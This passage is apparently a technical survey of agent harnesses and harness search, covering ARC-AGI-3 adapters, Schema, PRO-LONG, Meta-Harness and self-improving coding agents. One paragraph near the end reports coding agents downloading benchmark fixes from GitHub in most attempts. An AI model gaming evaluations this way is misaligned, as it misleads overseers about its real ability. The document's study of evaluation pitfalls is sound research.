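| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapter scored higher and cost less than the standard harness at every effort setting. Effort greatly affected scores in the standard harness, but with the adapter they varied by only about 3 points. The adapter runs also got cheaper as effort increased, perhaps because a model that thinks more before each move wastes fewer moves.

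The bottom row is the most surprising, with the score rising from 35.2% to 96.7%. If "none" really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had almost no reasoning to retain, so most of the gain would have to come from how it handled the rest of the history. This is a guess, because ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately either.

ARC Prize compared 167 cases, from the public and semi-private sets, in which both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens in those cases, so the savings don't come only from the standard harness getting stuck on hard games. Across all runs, the adapter was about 3.7 times as fast as the standard harness.

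At maximum effort in the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The high-effort run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

Newer models show the same gap. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the adapter, the first perfect score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%. The best model scored 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, so models have improved very much even without the adapter.

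### Writing the rules as a program

A summary can say that an action rotates the container, but it can't work out what the board will look like after six rotations and a dip. A program can. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduced Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as code. It works roughly like this:

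1. The model decides which groups of coloured cells are objects and which of their properties matter, such as position or direction.
2. It writes a function, `step(grid, action)`, that predicts the next board.
3. The harness runs the function on past moves and compares its predictions with what happened.
4. The model fixes the function wherever a prediction was wrong.
5. A search program tries out sequences of moves inside the function until it finds one that should win.
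6. The model plays those moves in the real game, and goes back to step 4 if the board doesn't change as predicted.

The check in step 3 takes only a few lines:

```
for board, action, next_board in history:
    if step(board, action) != next_board:
        report(board, action, next_board)
```

This is a refinement loop that checks programs against the game's history. Refinement doesn't lower the score, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only real moves. As with the ARC-AGI-2 solvers, a wrong program can still fit everything seen so far. The history also shows how the board changes but contains no example of winning until the player wins a level, so a function can predict every board perfectly and still leave the search program without a goal.

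Schema's search is breadth-first, so it tries every one-move sequence, then every two-move sequence, and so on. If the function is right, the first solution it finds is the shortest. With four possible moves, there are about a million sequences of length ten, and far too many of length fifty for any computer to try. But many sequences lead to the same position, and the program only needs to visit each position once. In the game m0r0, for example, the player moves two blocks through a maze. If the maze had 100 squares, the blocks could occupy at most 10,000 pairs of positions, which a computer can search almost instantly.

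Models sometimes do all this without a harness designed for it. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 wrote its own simulator for m0r0 and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. In the maze game tu93, ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra build a small library of four programs, first for navigation, then for combat, then for moving patrols, and finally for checking predictions against the actual boards.

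### How Schema reached 99%

Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize hasn't verified either result. Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction alone, which suggests that better memory still left it a lot of room to improve.

Both Schema scores depend on a rule for repeating games with low scores. For the first, Opus 4.8 played every game. If it scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 also played it, and Zeng and colleagues kept the higher score. For the second, Sol played at xhigh effort, then repeated its low-scoring games at maximum effort.

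This rule would raise the average even if the model and settings were the same both times. Suppose a system has an equal chance of scoring 90 or 40 on a game, for an average of 65. Half the time it scores 90 and stops. The other half, it scores 40 and plays again, with an equal chance of ending on 90 or 40. The average is now 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 = 77.5, a gain of 12.5 points.

Zeng and colleagues state the rule openly, and it is a fair way to find out which games the harness can solve. It is less suitable for measuring how efficiently a model plays a game it hasn't seen before, which ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test, because actions in the discarded attempt don't count. A model also isn't given its score during a game, so it couldn't use the score to decide when to request a second try.

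Scores also depend on how many actions a run is allowed. Some of Schema's runs took up to 3,000 actions. When Fox and colleagues rescored them with a limit of 500 actions per game, the Claude result fell from 99.0% to 84.4%.

Other harnesses that use programs as game models have had mixed results. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores, OPINE-World is listed at 78.4% on the public games, at a cost of $1,040. One of its agents plays while another rewrites the game model and tries to break it. A system by Ruiyang Yu and colleagues, which also keeps its account of the game in Python files, scored 19.8% for $115.

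It's hard to tell which parts of these systems matter. An earlier harness by Sergey Rodionov combined an executable game model, regular simplification of the code, and exact checking against past boards. Rodionov (2026) acknowledges in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that this made it unclear which idea was responsible for the performance.

### A complete log that the model can search

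PRO-LONG, the harness by Fox and colleagues, leaves out most of this machinery. After each action, it adds the action number, the level, the model's plan, the action and the resulting board to a text file. It never summarises or deletes anything. The model sees the current board and can search the file with ordinary tools or Python programs. The prompt is about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 for Rodionov's harness.

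A complete log avoids the main problem with notes and summaries, which is that the model has to decide in advance what to keep. If the model realises at move 150 that the colour of a tile at move 12 was important, it can look the colour up. But the logs get very long, in some cases more than 320,000 lines, so the model has to be good at searching them.

Fox and colleagues measured both parts of this design with GPT-5.5 on the public games, with a limit of 500 actions:

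| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Coding agent with all its tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, with file reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, with text search added | 27.2% |
| Log, with Python added | 38.3% |
| Log, with file writing and editing added | 41.2% |

The log without search was no better than all the tools without the log. The gain came from having both the log and search, much as code and worked examples helped CodeAdapt far more together than separately. Letting the model write notes added only 3 points once it had the log and Python. Wiping the model's other files after every call made almost no difference when it had the log, but lowered the score by about 4 points when it didn't.

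The log also made the agent less dependent on its context window, because the agent could look up what it had forgotten. As Fox and colleagues lowered the length at which Codex compacts the conversation, from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent without a log got steadily worse. PRO-LONG, which has the log, scored 44.3%, slightly above its usual result but within the margin of error.

The benefit of a log depended on the game. On m0r0, PRO-LONG scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without a log averaged 34.2%. On cd82, both did well, which Fox and colleagues attribute to the board showing most of what the player needs to know at any time. GPT-5.5 could therefore play cd82 well as an ordinary coding agent with no special memory, although in ARC Prize's analysis it had mistaken the game for one about sand.

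With GPT-5.5, Rodionov's harness scored 45.1%, slightly higher than PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. With Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 actions, PRO-LONG averaged 94.6% in a single run, which cost $1,500. Repeating some of the games and keeping the better scores raised the average to 97.4% and the total cost to $1,750. Schema's retained runs alone cost $6,447.

These are all public games, and Fox and colleagues point out that two of their models came out after the benchmark, so the models might have seen something about the games in training. That would affect the comparison between harnesses less, since the agent without a log would have had the same advantage.

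They also tested PRO-LONG on NetHack, an old dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single game can take more than 10,000 actions. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got that far would go on to win. Each agent played the same dungeon five times, and PRO-LONG kept its log from one game to the next. With GPT-5.6, its best score in the five games averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. The difference was much smaller in the first game, when the log held nothing from earlier games.

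### Perfect scores on the public games

By the autumn, several groups had reached or nearly reached 100% on the public set with Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA reported 100% for its agent system AVO, which completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. AVO began as a system for speeding up programs on graphics chips. It has a persistent memory of earlier work and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent stops making progress. NVIDIA deliberately didn't add a layer for writing game models. A strong language model therefore doesn't seem to need one, although AVO is a coding agent and can still write programs.

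Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result using PRO-LONG's log design and the same model. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Strands Agents published its code. The developers reported both results themselves.

Both companies compare their scores with about 30% for Opus 5 alone, based on the verified score of 30.16% at high effort in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's official scores are for the semi-private games, so the scores being compared differ in test set as well as harness. NVIDIA also used a different effort setting and warns readers not to treat the 70-point gap as AVO's contribution. Strands Agents is less careful and presents the gap as a measure of "how much intelligence gets left on the table" without a harness.

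NVIDIA also compares AVO with VISTA, another harness that completed all 183 levels with Opus 5. VISTA took 7,542 actions and AVO took 12% fewer, but the two harnesses differ in memory, context management and how they present the board to the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. When several harnesses complete every level with the same model, the public games can no longer show which is best.

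The ARC Prize 2026 competition is a stricter test because it uses the fully private games. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal's account of the results announced on December 4. The winning entries are open source and can run offline, so the score didn't depend on a commercial model such as Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The score isn't directly comparable with those on the semi-private games, and competition entries can be built specifically for the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%, which nobody has claimed. Fox and colleagues won first place in the competition's paper track for PRO-LONG.

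### A common interface or the provider's own settings

ARC Prize designed its standard harness to give every model the same minimal interface. It argues that a truly general AI should be able to handle a new game under those conditions, and that a specialised harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it.

For an early test, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. Neither game was one of the three, so the harness did carry over to at least one game it wasn't built around. ARC Prize concluded that performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but the results seem to show only that the benefit was very uneven.

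OpenAI argues that a benchmark should use the settings that people use in practice. Its models run with retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, so a score without them measures a setup that hardly anyone uses. Using these settings is also hard to call overfitting, because they contain no information about ARC-AGI-3. The 99.9% score on semi-private games strongly supports this point, since a trick that worked only on the public games wouldn't have produced it.

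The comparison with people also partly supports OpenAI. ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, which a model cannot do if its reasoning is discarded after every move. ARC Prize objects that the testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, which is a good reason to treat PRO-LONG's scores separately.

Still, there are good reasons to keep the standard harness. Each provider builds its own version of these features, so if two models score differently in their adapters, the cause could be the models or the compaction. The retained reasoning is also hidden from ARC Prize, while anyone can read the standard harness's notes to see where a model went wrong. The standard harness also separates the leading models more clearly, with Gemini 4 Argon 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with a gap of 2.5 points between the two in their adapters.

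ARC Prize decided in September to report both scores, clearly labeled. The adapter score is the better guide for someone who plans to use a model through its provider's own tools. A developer whose harness stores only the visible conversation can expect a score closer to the standard one, and can probably raise it a lot by changing what the harness stores.

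## Programs that write harnesses

People designed most of the harnesses described so far. A developer reads failed runs, guesses what went wrong, changes the code and runs the tests again. A coding agent can do each of those steps, so a program can automate the cycle, which is called harness search.

A search needs a store of candidate harnesses, a model that proposes new ones, a set of tasks for scoring them, and a rule for choosing the winner. It also needs a held-out test set, which plays no part in the search:

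```
store = starting harnesses, with their scores
repeat until the budget runs out:
    new = proposer(store)
    if new runs without crashing:
        store.add(new, score(new, search_tasks))
best = choose(store)
report(score(best, test_tasks))
```

The base model, *M*, stays fixed. The search looks for the harness

*H*\* = argmax over *H* of E[*r*(τ, *x*)]

where *x* is a task, τ is the record of one run of *M* inside *H* on that task, and *r* is the score for that run. GEPA searches for prompts in much the same way, but a harness search can change any part of the code, including which calls happen and in what order.

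The held-out test matters because picking the harness with the highest score favors luck as well as skill. Suppose a search tries 60 harnesses on 50 tasks, and each harness has a 50% chance of solving any task. The scores will vary by about 7 points (one standard deviation) through chance alone, and the best of the 60 will typically score around 66%. On new tasks, that 16-point gain disappears. Real candidates often share code and fail on the same tasks, so the effect is usually smaller, but it is still present.

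### Agents that edit their own code

Hu, Lu and Clune described an early version of this loop in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). A model reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, and writes it as a single function. It then reviews the design twice to make sure it is new, and can refine it in up to five rounds. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists several later systems that also repeatedly sample a design and evaluate it.

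*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) had an agent edit its own code instead of having one program write another. The agent's score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 14 rounds. Among other changes, it added a tool that finds where a given name is defined in code. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems, its score rose only from 65% to 67%. The agent had probably become better at navigating large codebases, which doesn't help much with a short, isolated problem.

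The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites itself, but keeps a branching archive of its earlier versions. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, according to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). The original paper, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), used 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and calculated that the best verified open-source agent built by people scored 51.0% on the same 200. So by the spring of 2025, automatic search had produced an agent that roughly matched the best open-source one built by people on these tasks.

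These systems tend to build on whichever version scores highest, on the assumption that a better coder will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's coding score often doesn't match its ability to improve itself. Suppose agent A scores 50%, but its edited versions score 44% and 45%, while agent B scores 40% and its edited versions score 52% and 55%. Choosing by score would pick A, although B is the better starting point. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the combined scores of its descendants, so it would pick B.

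Live-SWE-agent edits its harness while it works on a real task, instead of in a separate search beforehand. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent starts with a minimal harness and adds to it as the current problem requires. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, a much smaller gain than the earlier ones, but from a much higher starting score.

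Many of these experiments use small test sets. As recently as November 2026, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* reused a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified from the Darwin Gödel Machine work. Each task is worth 2 percentage points of the score. Half the tasks come from Django and half from Sphinx, both Python projects.

### How Meta-Harness searches

Earlier search programs usually gave the proposer a small amount of information, such as the code and score of a few previous candidates or a short summary of what went wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for harnesses, because a decision about what to store can cause a failure many steps later. Meta-Harness, which they introduced in March 2026, keeps everything:

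1. The system scores a few existing harnesses on the search tasks. It saves each one's code, scores and complete run records in a folder.
2. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches those folders and opens whatever files it wants.
3. The agent works out why earlier candidates failed and writes new harnesses, each as a single Python file.
4. A quick test rejects any file that doesn't run properly.
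5. The system scores the rest, saves their records, and goes back to step 2.
6. At the end, the candidates with the best trade-offs between accuracy and prompt length go on to the held-out test.

This is similar to PRO-LONG's searchable log of a game, but here the log covers the design of a harness. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far too many to put in a prompt. In the search on Terminal-Bench 2, the agent read a median of 82 files per round, split about evenly between old code and run records.

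A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues don't give a cost in dollars. People still have a lot of influence on the result because they write the proposer's instructions. Improving those instructions made more difference than running more rounds, and the paper recommends a few short trial searches to debug them.

### Three tests of Meta-Harness

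The first test was text classification with GPT-OSS-120B. The harness receives labelled examples one at a time, chooses what to store, and then labels new ones. In LawBench, the labels are the criminal charges in a legal case; in Symptom2Disease, they are diagnoses; and in USPTO, they are the chemicals that would react to make a given molecule. ACE is a hand-designed harness that builds up notes from its experience.

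| Test accuracy | LawBench | Symptom2Disease | USPTO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 7.0% | 63.2% | 12.0% | 27.4% |
| All examples in the prompt | 29.0% | 78.3% | 15.0% | 40.8% |
| ACE | 29.0% | 77.8% | 16.0% | 40.9% |
| Meta-Harness | 45.0% | 86.8% | 14.0% | 48.6% |

Meta-Harness beat ACE by 7.7 points while using less than a quarter as much context. LawBench accounts for 5.3 of those points, and the new harness did slightly worse than ACE on USPTO.

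The winning program builds a single prompt that lists all the possible labels, shows the most relevant example of each, and then shows pairs of very similar examples with different labels. The pairs help the model with the distinctions it is most likely to get wrong. Another candidate made a draft guess first, then looked up five examples that supported it and five that contradicted it. That version used much less context but averaged only 40.1%.

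An ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see which ones matter, supports keeping full records. When the proposer had only earlier code and scores, its best harness reached 41.3% on the search tasks. Adding summaries written by a model lowered this to 38.7%. With the full records, the best harness reached 56.7%.

Other search methods got the same number of evaluations and the same proposer model as Meta-Harness. GEPA's best harness scored 40.2%, OpenEvolve's 43.3% and TTT-Discover's 45.6%. Asking for new harnesses independently, with no search, gave 44.2%, better than GEPA and OpenEvolve. The budgets were equal only in evaluations, because Meta-Harness's proposer had far more text to work from, and reading it takes tokens.

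The second test gave the harness over 500,000 solved maths problems to search for useful examples. Meta-Harness produced 109 candidate harnesses, and Lee and colleagues chose one using GPT-OSS-20B. They tried it on 200 new Olympiad-level problems with five models. Average accuracy was 38.8%, up from 34.1% when the models were given no examples.

The paper describes all five models as held out, but one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, was used to help select the harness. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result. GPT-OSS-20B gained 3.0 points, so the other four must have gained about 5.1 on average.

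A more serious problem is that ordinary retrieval provides most of the same benefit. BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, gained 3.4 points. Retrieving five examples by similarity of meaning gained 4.0, though it made two of the models slightly worse. The search therefore gained only 1.3 points more than BM25, or between two and three problems out of 200.

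The harness it found is still sensible. It uses keywords to sort problems into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, then picks examples differently for each. For geometry, it takes the two closest matches and one hard reference problem. For combinatorics, it removes near-duplicates and takes difficulty into account. The proposer made this program by combining two earlier candidates, one better at geometry and the other at combinatorics.

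For the third test, Terminal-Bench 2, the search began with two strong open-source harnesses. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness it produced scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the better of the two. ForgeCode is listed at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from its public code. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, their harness scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the next best agent.

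These are the least convincing results, because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. The lead over Terminus-KIRA is only about one and a half tasks. During the search, Terminus-KIRA scored 64.4%, 10 points below its leaderboard score, so the conditions of a run can matter much more than the difference between these two harnesses.

The first two candidates in the search log each combined a plausible bug fix with a new instruction to clean up files, and both scored about 6 points lower than the original. The proposer identified the instruction as the common element and tested the fixes without it, which recovered most of the lost points. Three more attempts to change the agent's main loop also failed. The winning change came in round seven, when the proposer left the loop unchanged and had the harness list the installed programming languages, package managers and files before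 the first model call. This saved the model a few turns of looking around.

The change is useful but small. The new harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks, mostly ones that need unusual software.

### Poetiq's design system

Poetiq sells the results of a harness search, but it hasn't published how the search works. According to its funding announcement, *Poetiq Raises $45.8M for AI Meta-System, Surpasses Top LLMs on Industry Benchmark*, a client supplies a problem and a few hundred examples, and the system generates an agent and keeps improving it. Outsiders can test the agents, but they can't tell how many candidates the system tried, what information the proposer received, or how much human help it had.

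In May 2026, Poetiq reported that a harness it had tuned on Gemini 3.1 Pro raised that model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro from 78.6% to 90.9%. It also reported a rise from 89.6% to 93.9% for GPT-5.5 High, which it hadn't used to tune the harness.

Three of these percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 164: 149 for Gemini with the harness, 147 for GPT-5.5 alone and 154 for GPT-5.5 with the harness. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) counts 166 and 167 problems in two of the benchmark's quarterly sets, so 164 is a plausible size. If so, the harness helped GPT-5.5 solve seven more problems, leaving 10 unsolved instead of 17.

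Gemini's original 78.6% doesn't match a whole number of solved problems out of 164, because 129 would round to 78.7%. The comparison mixes public leaderboard scores with Poetiq's own measurements, which may explain the mismatch, so some of the 12-point gain could come from differences in how the two tests were run. The percentages for the hard problems fit a set of only about a dozen, where one extra solution adds around 8 points, so those scores are very weak evidence.

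The gain on GPT-5.5 is the more useful result because it suggests that the harness suits programming problems and not just Gemini. But these scores, like Poetiq's ARC scores, lack a baseline that uses the same number of model calls.

In February, Poetiq had also scored 55% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. *The Age of AI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company, puts the cost of the optimisation at under $100,000. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the exam's creators, explains that they built it because models were already scoring over 90% on older tests. Poetiq's lead is about 48 questions out of 2,500, and a difference in tools such as web search could easily account for it. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, so the lead is no longer a useful comparison with the best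 models.

### More reliable or more capable

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, distinguish two ways a search can raise a score. Expansion gets a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, while elicitation gets it to succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell the two apart, they ran each system up to 128 times on every task.

Their measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a task has *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is

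pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all the chosen runs are failures. A task with 4 successes in 64 runs has a pass@1 of 6%, a pass@10 of 50% and a pass@64 of 100%. A harness that makes those successes more common will raise pass@1 a lot and leave pass@64 where it was.

Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer, to develop a harness for GPT-OSS-20B on the same three classification datasets. They compared GPT-OSS-20B in this harness with both GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B in a simple harness that puts labelled examples in the prompt.

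| Dataset | Measure | 20B, simple | 20B, optimised | 120B, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | pass@1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| | pass@64 | 53.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Symptom2Disease | pass@1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| | pass@64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| USPTO | pass@1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| | pass@64 | 28.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |

The difference is clearest on LawBench. The optimised harness more than doubled the small model's accuracy on a single attempt and put it well ahead of the larger model, but the larger model led after 64 attempts. Of the 25-point gain, 21 points came from cases that the small model could already sometimes get right. With the new harness, it solved seven cases that it had never solved with the old one, but no longer solved four others.

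For someone who gets one answer per case, 44% is much better than 19%. The pass@64 score matters if a checker can pick out the right attempt, or if a developer wants to train a model on its own rare successes.

Optimising a harness can expand what a model can do more when the harness controls what information the model gets. Kim and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, which has questions that require two rounds of searching. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the page on the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs. The optimised harness searched for Litto by name, found the page 125 times and got the answer right 122 times. GEPA's tuned prompt dealt with a very similar weakness with an instruction to search for what was missing, so such a fix doesn't always require new code.

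The paper also argues that harness search does little for the hardest problems. On HotpotQA's hard questions, the optimised harnesses reached 70.7% to 73.2% after 128 attempts, compared with 70.7% for the original harness and 78.0% for the larger Qwen3-32B. None of the 40 candidates from one search beat the larger model on these questions. Another search with more hard questions raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3% but didn't change pass@128.

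These percentages fit a set of 41 questions, though, so the larger model's lead over the better harness would be 32 correct answers to 30. The scores on the hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, fit a set of 63 tasks. GPT-OSS-120B solved 52 of them with the original harness and 56 to 58 with the optimised ones. It also solved 58 with the original harness when set to think harder, so search improved its results on AppWorld, but no more than raising the effort setting did.

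### Rules that fit one test

Kim and colleagues tested the classification harness on three new datasets. After 64 attempts, it scored lower than the simple harness on all three, by 6 points on FiNER, 8 on GoEmotions and 11 on Banking77. It scored slightly higher on FiNER and GoEmotions with a single attempt, but that advantage disappeared when each system got a second.

The code shows what probably went wrong on Banking77. The harness chooses a prompt template with a rule roughly like this:

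```
if average_label_length > 40:
    use the template for long labels
else if number_of_labels >= 30:
    use the template that allows several labels
else:
    use the plain template
```

This works for LawBench, which has many short labels and allows several criminal charges per case. Banking77 also has many short labels, but each customer message has exactly one correct label. When one customer asked for a new card and mentioned living in the United States, the model answered with both "order_physical_card" and "country_support". Only the second was correct, so the whole answer counted as wrong.

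The proposer had found a real pattern in its three datasets, but the number and length of labels have nothing to do with how many of them an answer should contain. A person can at least find a rule like this by reading the program. It would be much harder to spot if training had put the same rule into the model's weights.

Lee and colleagues got better results with their own classification harness, which they tested on nine new datasets. It averaged 73.1% on a single attempt, compared with 70.2% for ACE. But on Banking77 it scored 82.7%, while a plain prompt with 32 examples scored 86.0%. A program can contain both general strategies and rules that work only on particular datasets, so an average over several datasets can hide a rule that fails badly on one of them.

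Grading can also reward the wrong improvement. HotpotQA's usual test requires an exact match, so it fails a model that answers a question about two dogs with a full sentence instead of just "Siberian Husky". Under that test, Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-8B on single attempts. When Kim and colleagues switched to a grader that accepts a correct answer inside a longer reply, the larger model did better. A search that used exact matching could raise scores a lot just by getting the model to write shorter answers.

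### Legal work in the wrong folder

In Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, an agent receives a set of legal documents and must produce a finished product, such as a memo or a draft contract. A model then grades the product against a long list of criteria. The grader looks only at files in one folder that have exactly the requested name.

Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) reports that the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in the benchmark's standard harness, met 63.4% of the criteria but didn't fully complete any task. In some cases it wrote a sound analysis but saved it under the wrong name, left it in a scratch folder, or never wrote the final file.

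Hugging Face ran a version of Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer. Each candidate was a copy of the current best harness with one change added. The search used 24 tasks, and the final test used a separate set of 100. On the test tasks, the share of criteria met rose to 80.1%, and the model fully completed five tasks.

The largest improvement, from 72.8% to 79.2% on the search tasks, came from code that put finished documents where the grader would find them. Another candidate dealt with a problem in the file-writing tool. When the model wrote a long document in several pieces, each piece overwrote the previous one, so only the ending survived. The new code rebuilt the document from the record of the run, with no further writing by the model. For one compliance manual, this raised the share of criteria met from 46.5% to 92.1%.

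These fixes are useful to anyone using the system, since a lawyer can't use a contract that disappears. But they mostly show that the original score underestimated the model's existing legal ability, rather than making the model better at law. Other harnesses can hide even more of a model's ability. In mini-swe-agent, the harness that did so well at finding contradictory memos, the same model met only 3.5% of the legal criteria and produced the expected type of file on just 7 of the 100 tasks.

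Hugging Face ran each candidate three times and kept it only if its score improved by at least one point. It estimated the noise that remained after three runs at about 0.8 points. But both scores in a comparison are noisy, so the difference between them varies by about 1.1 points, and a change with no effect would pass nearly one time in five. A bug also let through a candidate that was worse in every respect, because the program compared its score with an old one calculated by a different formula. The gain on the held-out tasks is much too large for these mistakes to explain, but some of the changes in the final harness may do nothing.

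Each evaluation on the search tasks cost roughly $120 to $160, and the search needed 22 of them, for a total of around $3,000. That doesn't include the proposer, which ran on a Claude subscription. Many companies could afford this, but the cost of grading limited the search set to 24 tasks, and the proposer can only fix problems that appear in those tasks.

Hugging Face also tried one of the intermediate harnesses, unchanged, on other models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same family, gained 14.4 points, while Nemotron-3 Ultra, from a different family, gained only 0.4. Code that repaired badly formatted tool calls helped Nemotron, but written advice tuned for DeepSeek made it worse on tasks it could already do, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

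By the end of the search, the best candidates' scores had levelled off at about 83% on the search tasks. On one tax problem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still missed about 30 of 107 criteria every time, mostly because its calculations weren't detailed enough or its citations weren't precise, which better file handling won't fix.

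## How much of the gain belongs to the harness

The size of a harness's gain depends heavily on the baseline. On the legal tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final harness beat the benchmark's standard one by 17 points and mini-swe-agent by 77. The larger gap is mostly due to mini-swe-agent being poorly suited to the tasks.

A fair comparison tests the harness and the baseline on the same tasks, with the same model version, effort setting, tools and budget. Nobody should have used those tasks to adjust the harness. The comparison also needs enough runs to put an interval around the difference. The baseline should be the best simple method available, usually repeated sampling rather than a single call.

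Agents can look up a benchmark's answers, so keeping the answers from them takes some work. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes early runs on SWE-bench Verified in which coding agents had web access. In 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han threw out those runs and cut off the network. The Center for AI Safety, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, warns that an agent with a command line may also find the fix in the project's own history. A harness that makes the fix easier to find will score higher without being better at solving problems.

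### Giving the baseline the same budget

The case for counting cost goes back to *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues. According to Arjmandi's summary in *Harness or Model?* (2026), the paper argues that agent leaderboards should report the cost of each result as well as its accuracy. Otherwise a developer can climb the rankings just by making more model calls.

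Suppose a model solves 50 of a benchmark's tasks on half of its attempts and the other 50, which are harder, on a tenth of its attempts. With one attempt per task, it solves 30 of the 100 tasks on average, at a cost of $0.10 per task. A new harness has the model plan, draft, criticise and revise, and uses a test suite to decide when to stop. With the harness, the model solves 80 tasks at $1 per task, which looks like a gain of 50 points.

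Now let the plain model spend up to $1 per task as well, on ten independent attempts, with the same test suite to pick out one that passes. If the tests are reliable, the chance of solving a task is

easy: 1 − 0.5^10 = 99.9%

hard: 1 − 0.9^10 = 65.1%

| Method | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30 | $0.10 |
| New harness | 80 | $1.00 |
| Up to ten attempts, stopping when one passes | 82.5 | $0.43 |

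The harness's lead has disappeared, and repeated sampling costs less than half as much, because most easy tasks need only an attempt or two. The planning, criticism and revision contributed nothing. A loop of a few lines would have used the test suite just as well, though the harness's developer could fairly say that the suite is part of the harness.

This result depends on having tests. Without them, repeated sampling has to choose by vote, and a right answer found in one attempt out of ten will often lose. Some harnesses also beat repeated sampling when both have a good checker. Mind Evolution did so on travel plans, at a lower cost.

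On Terminal-Bench, Kwok, Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the ForgeCode harness five times per task and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the runs and select one. This simple baseline raised the score from 81.8% to 86.4%, about four more tasks out of 89. A new harness that costs five times as much to run as ForgeCode should therefore have to beat 86.4%, not 81.8%, before anyone credits its design.

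### When a lead could be luck

Running both harnesses on the same tasks prevents either from getting an easier set by luck. The difference between their scores then depends only on the tasks that one harness solves and the other fails, since a task that both solve or both fail doesn't favour either.

There may be very few of these. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han found that two runs typically disagreed on about six. If the harnesses were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all six would fall on the same side with probability

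2 × (1/2)^6 = 1/32, or about 3%

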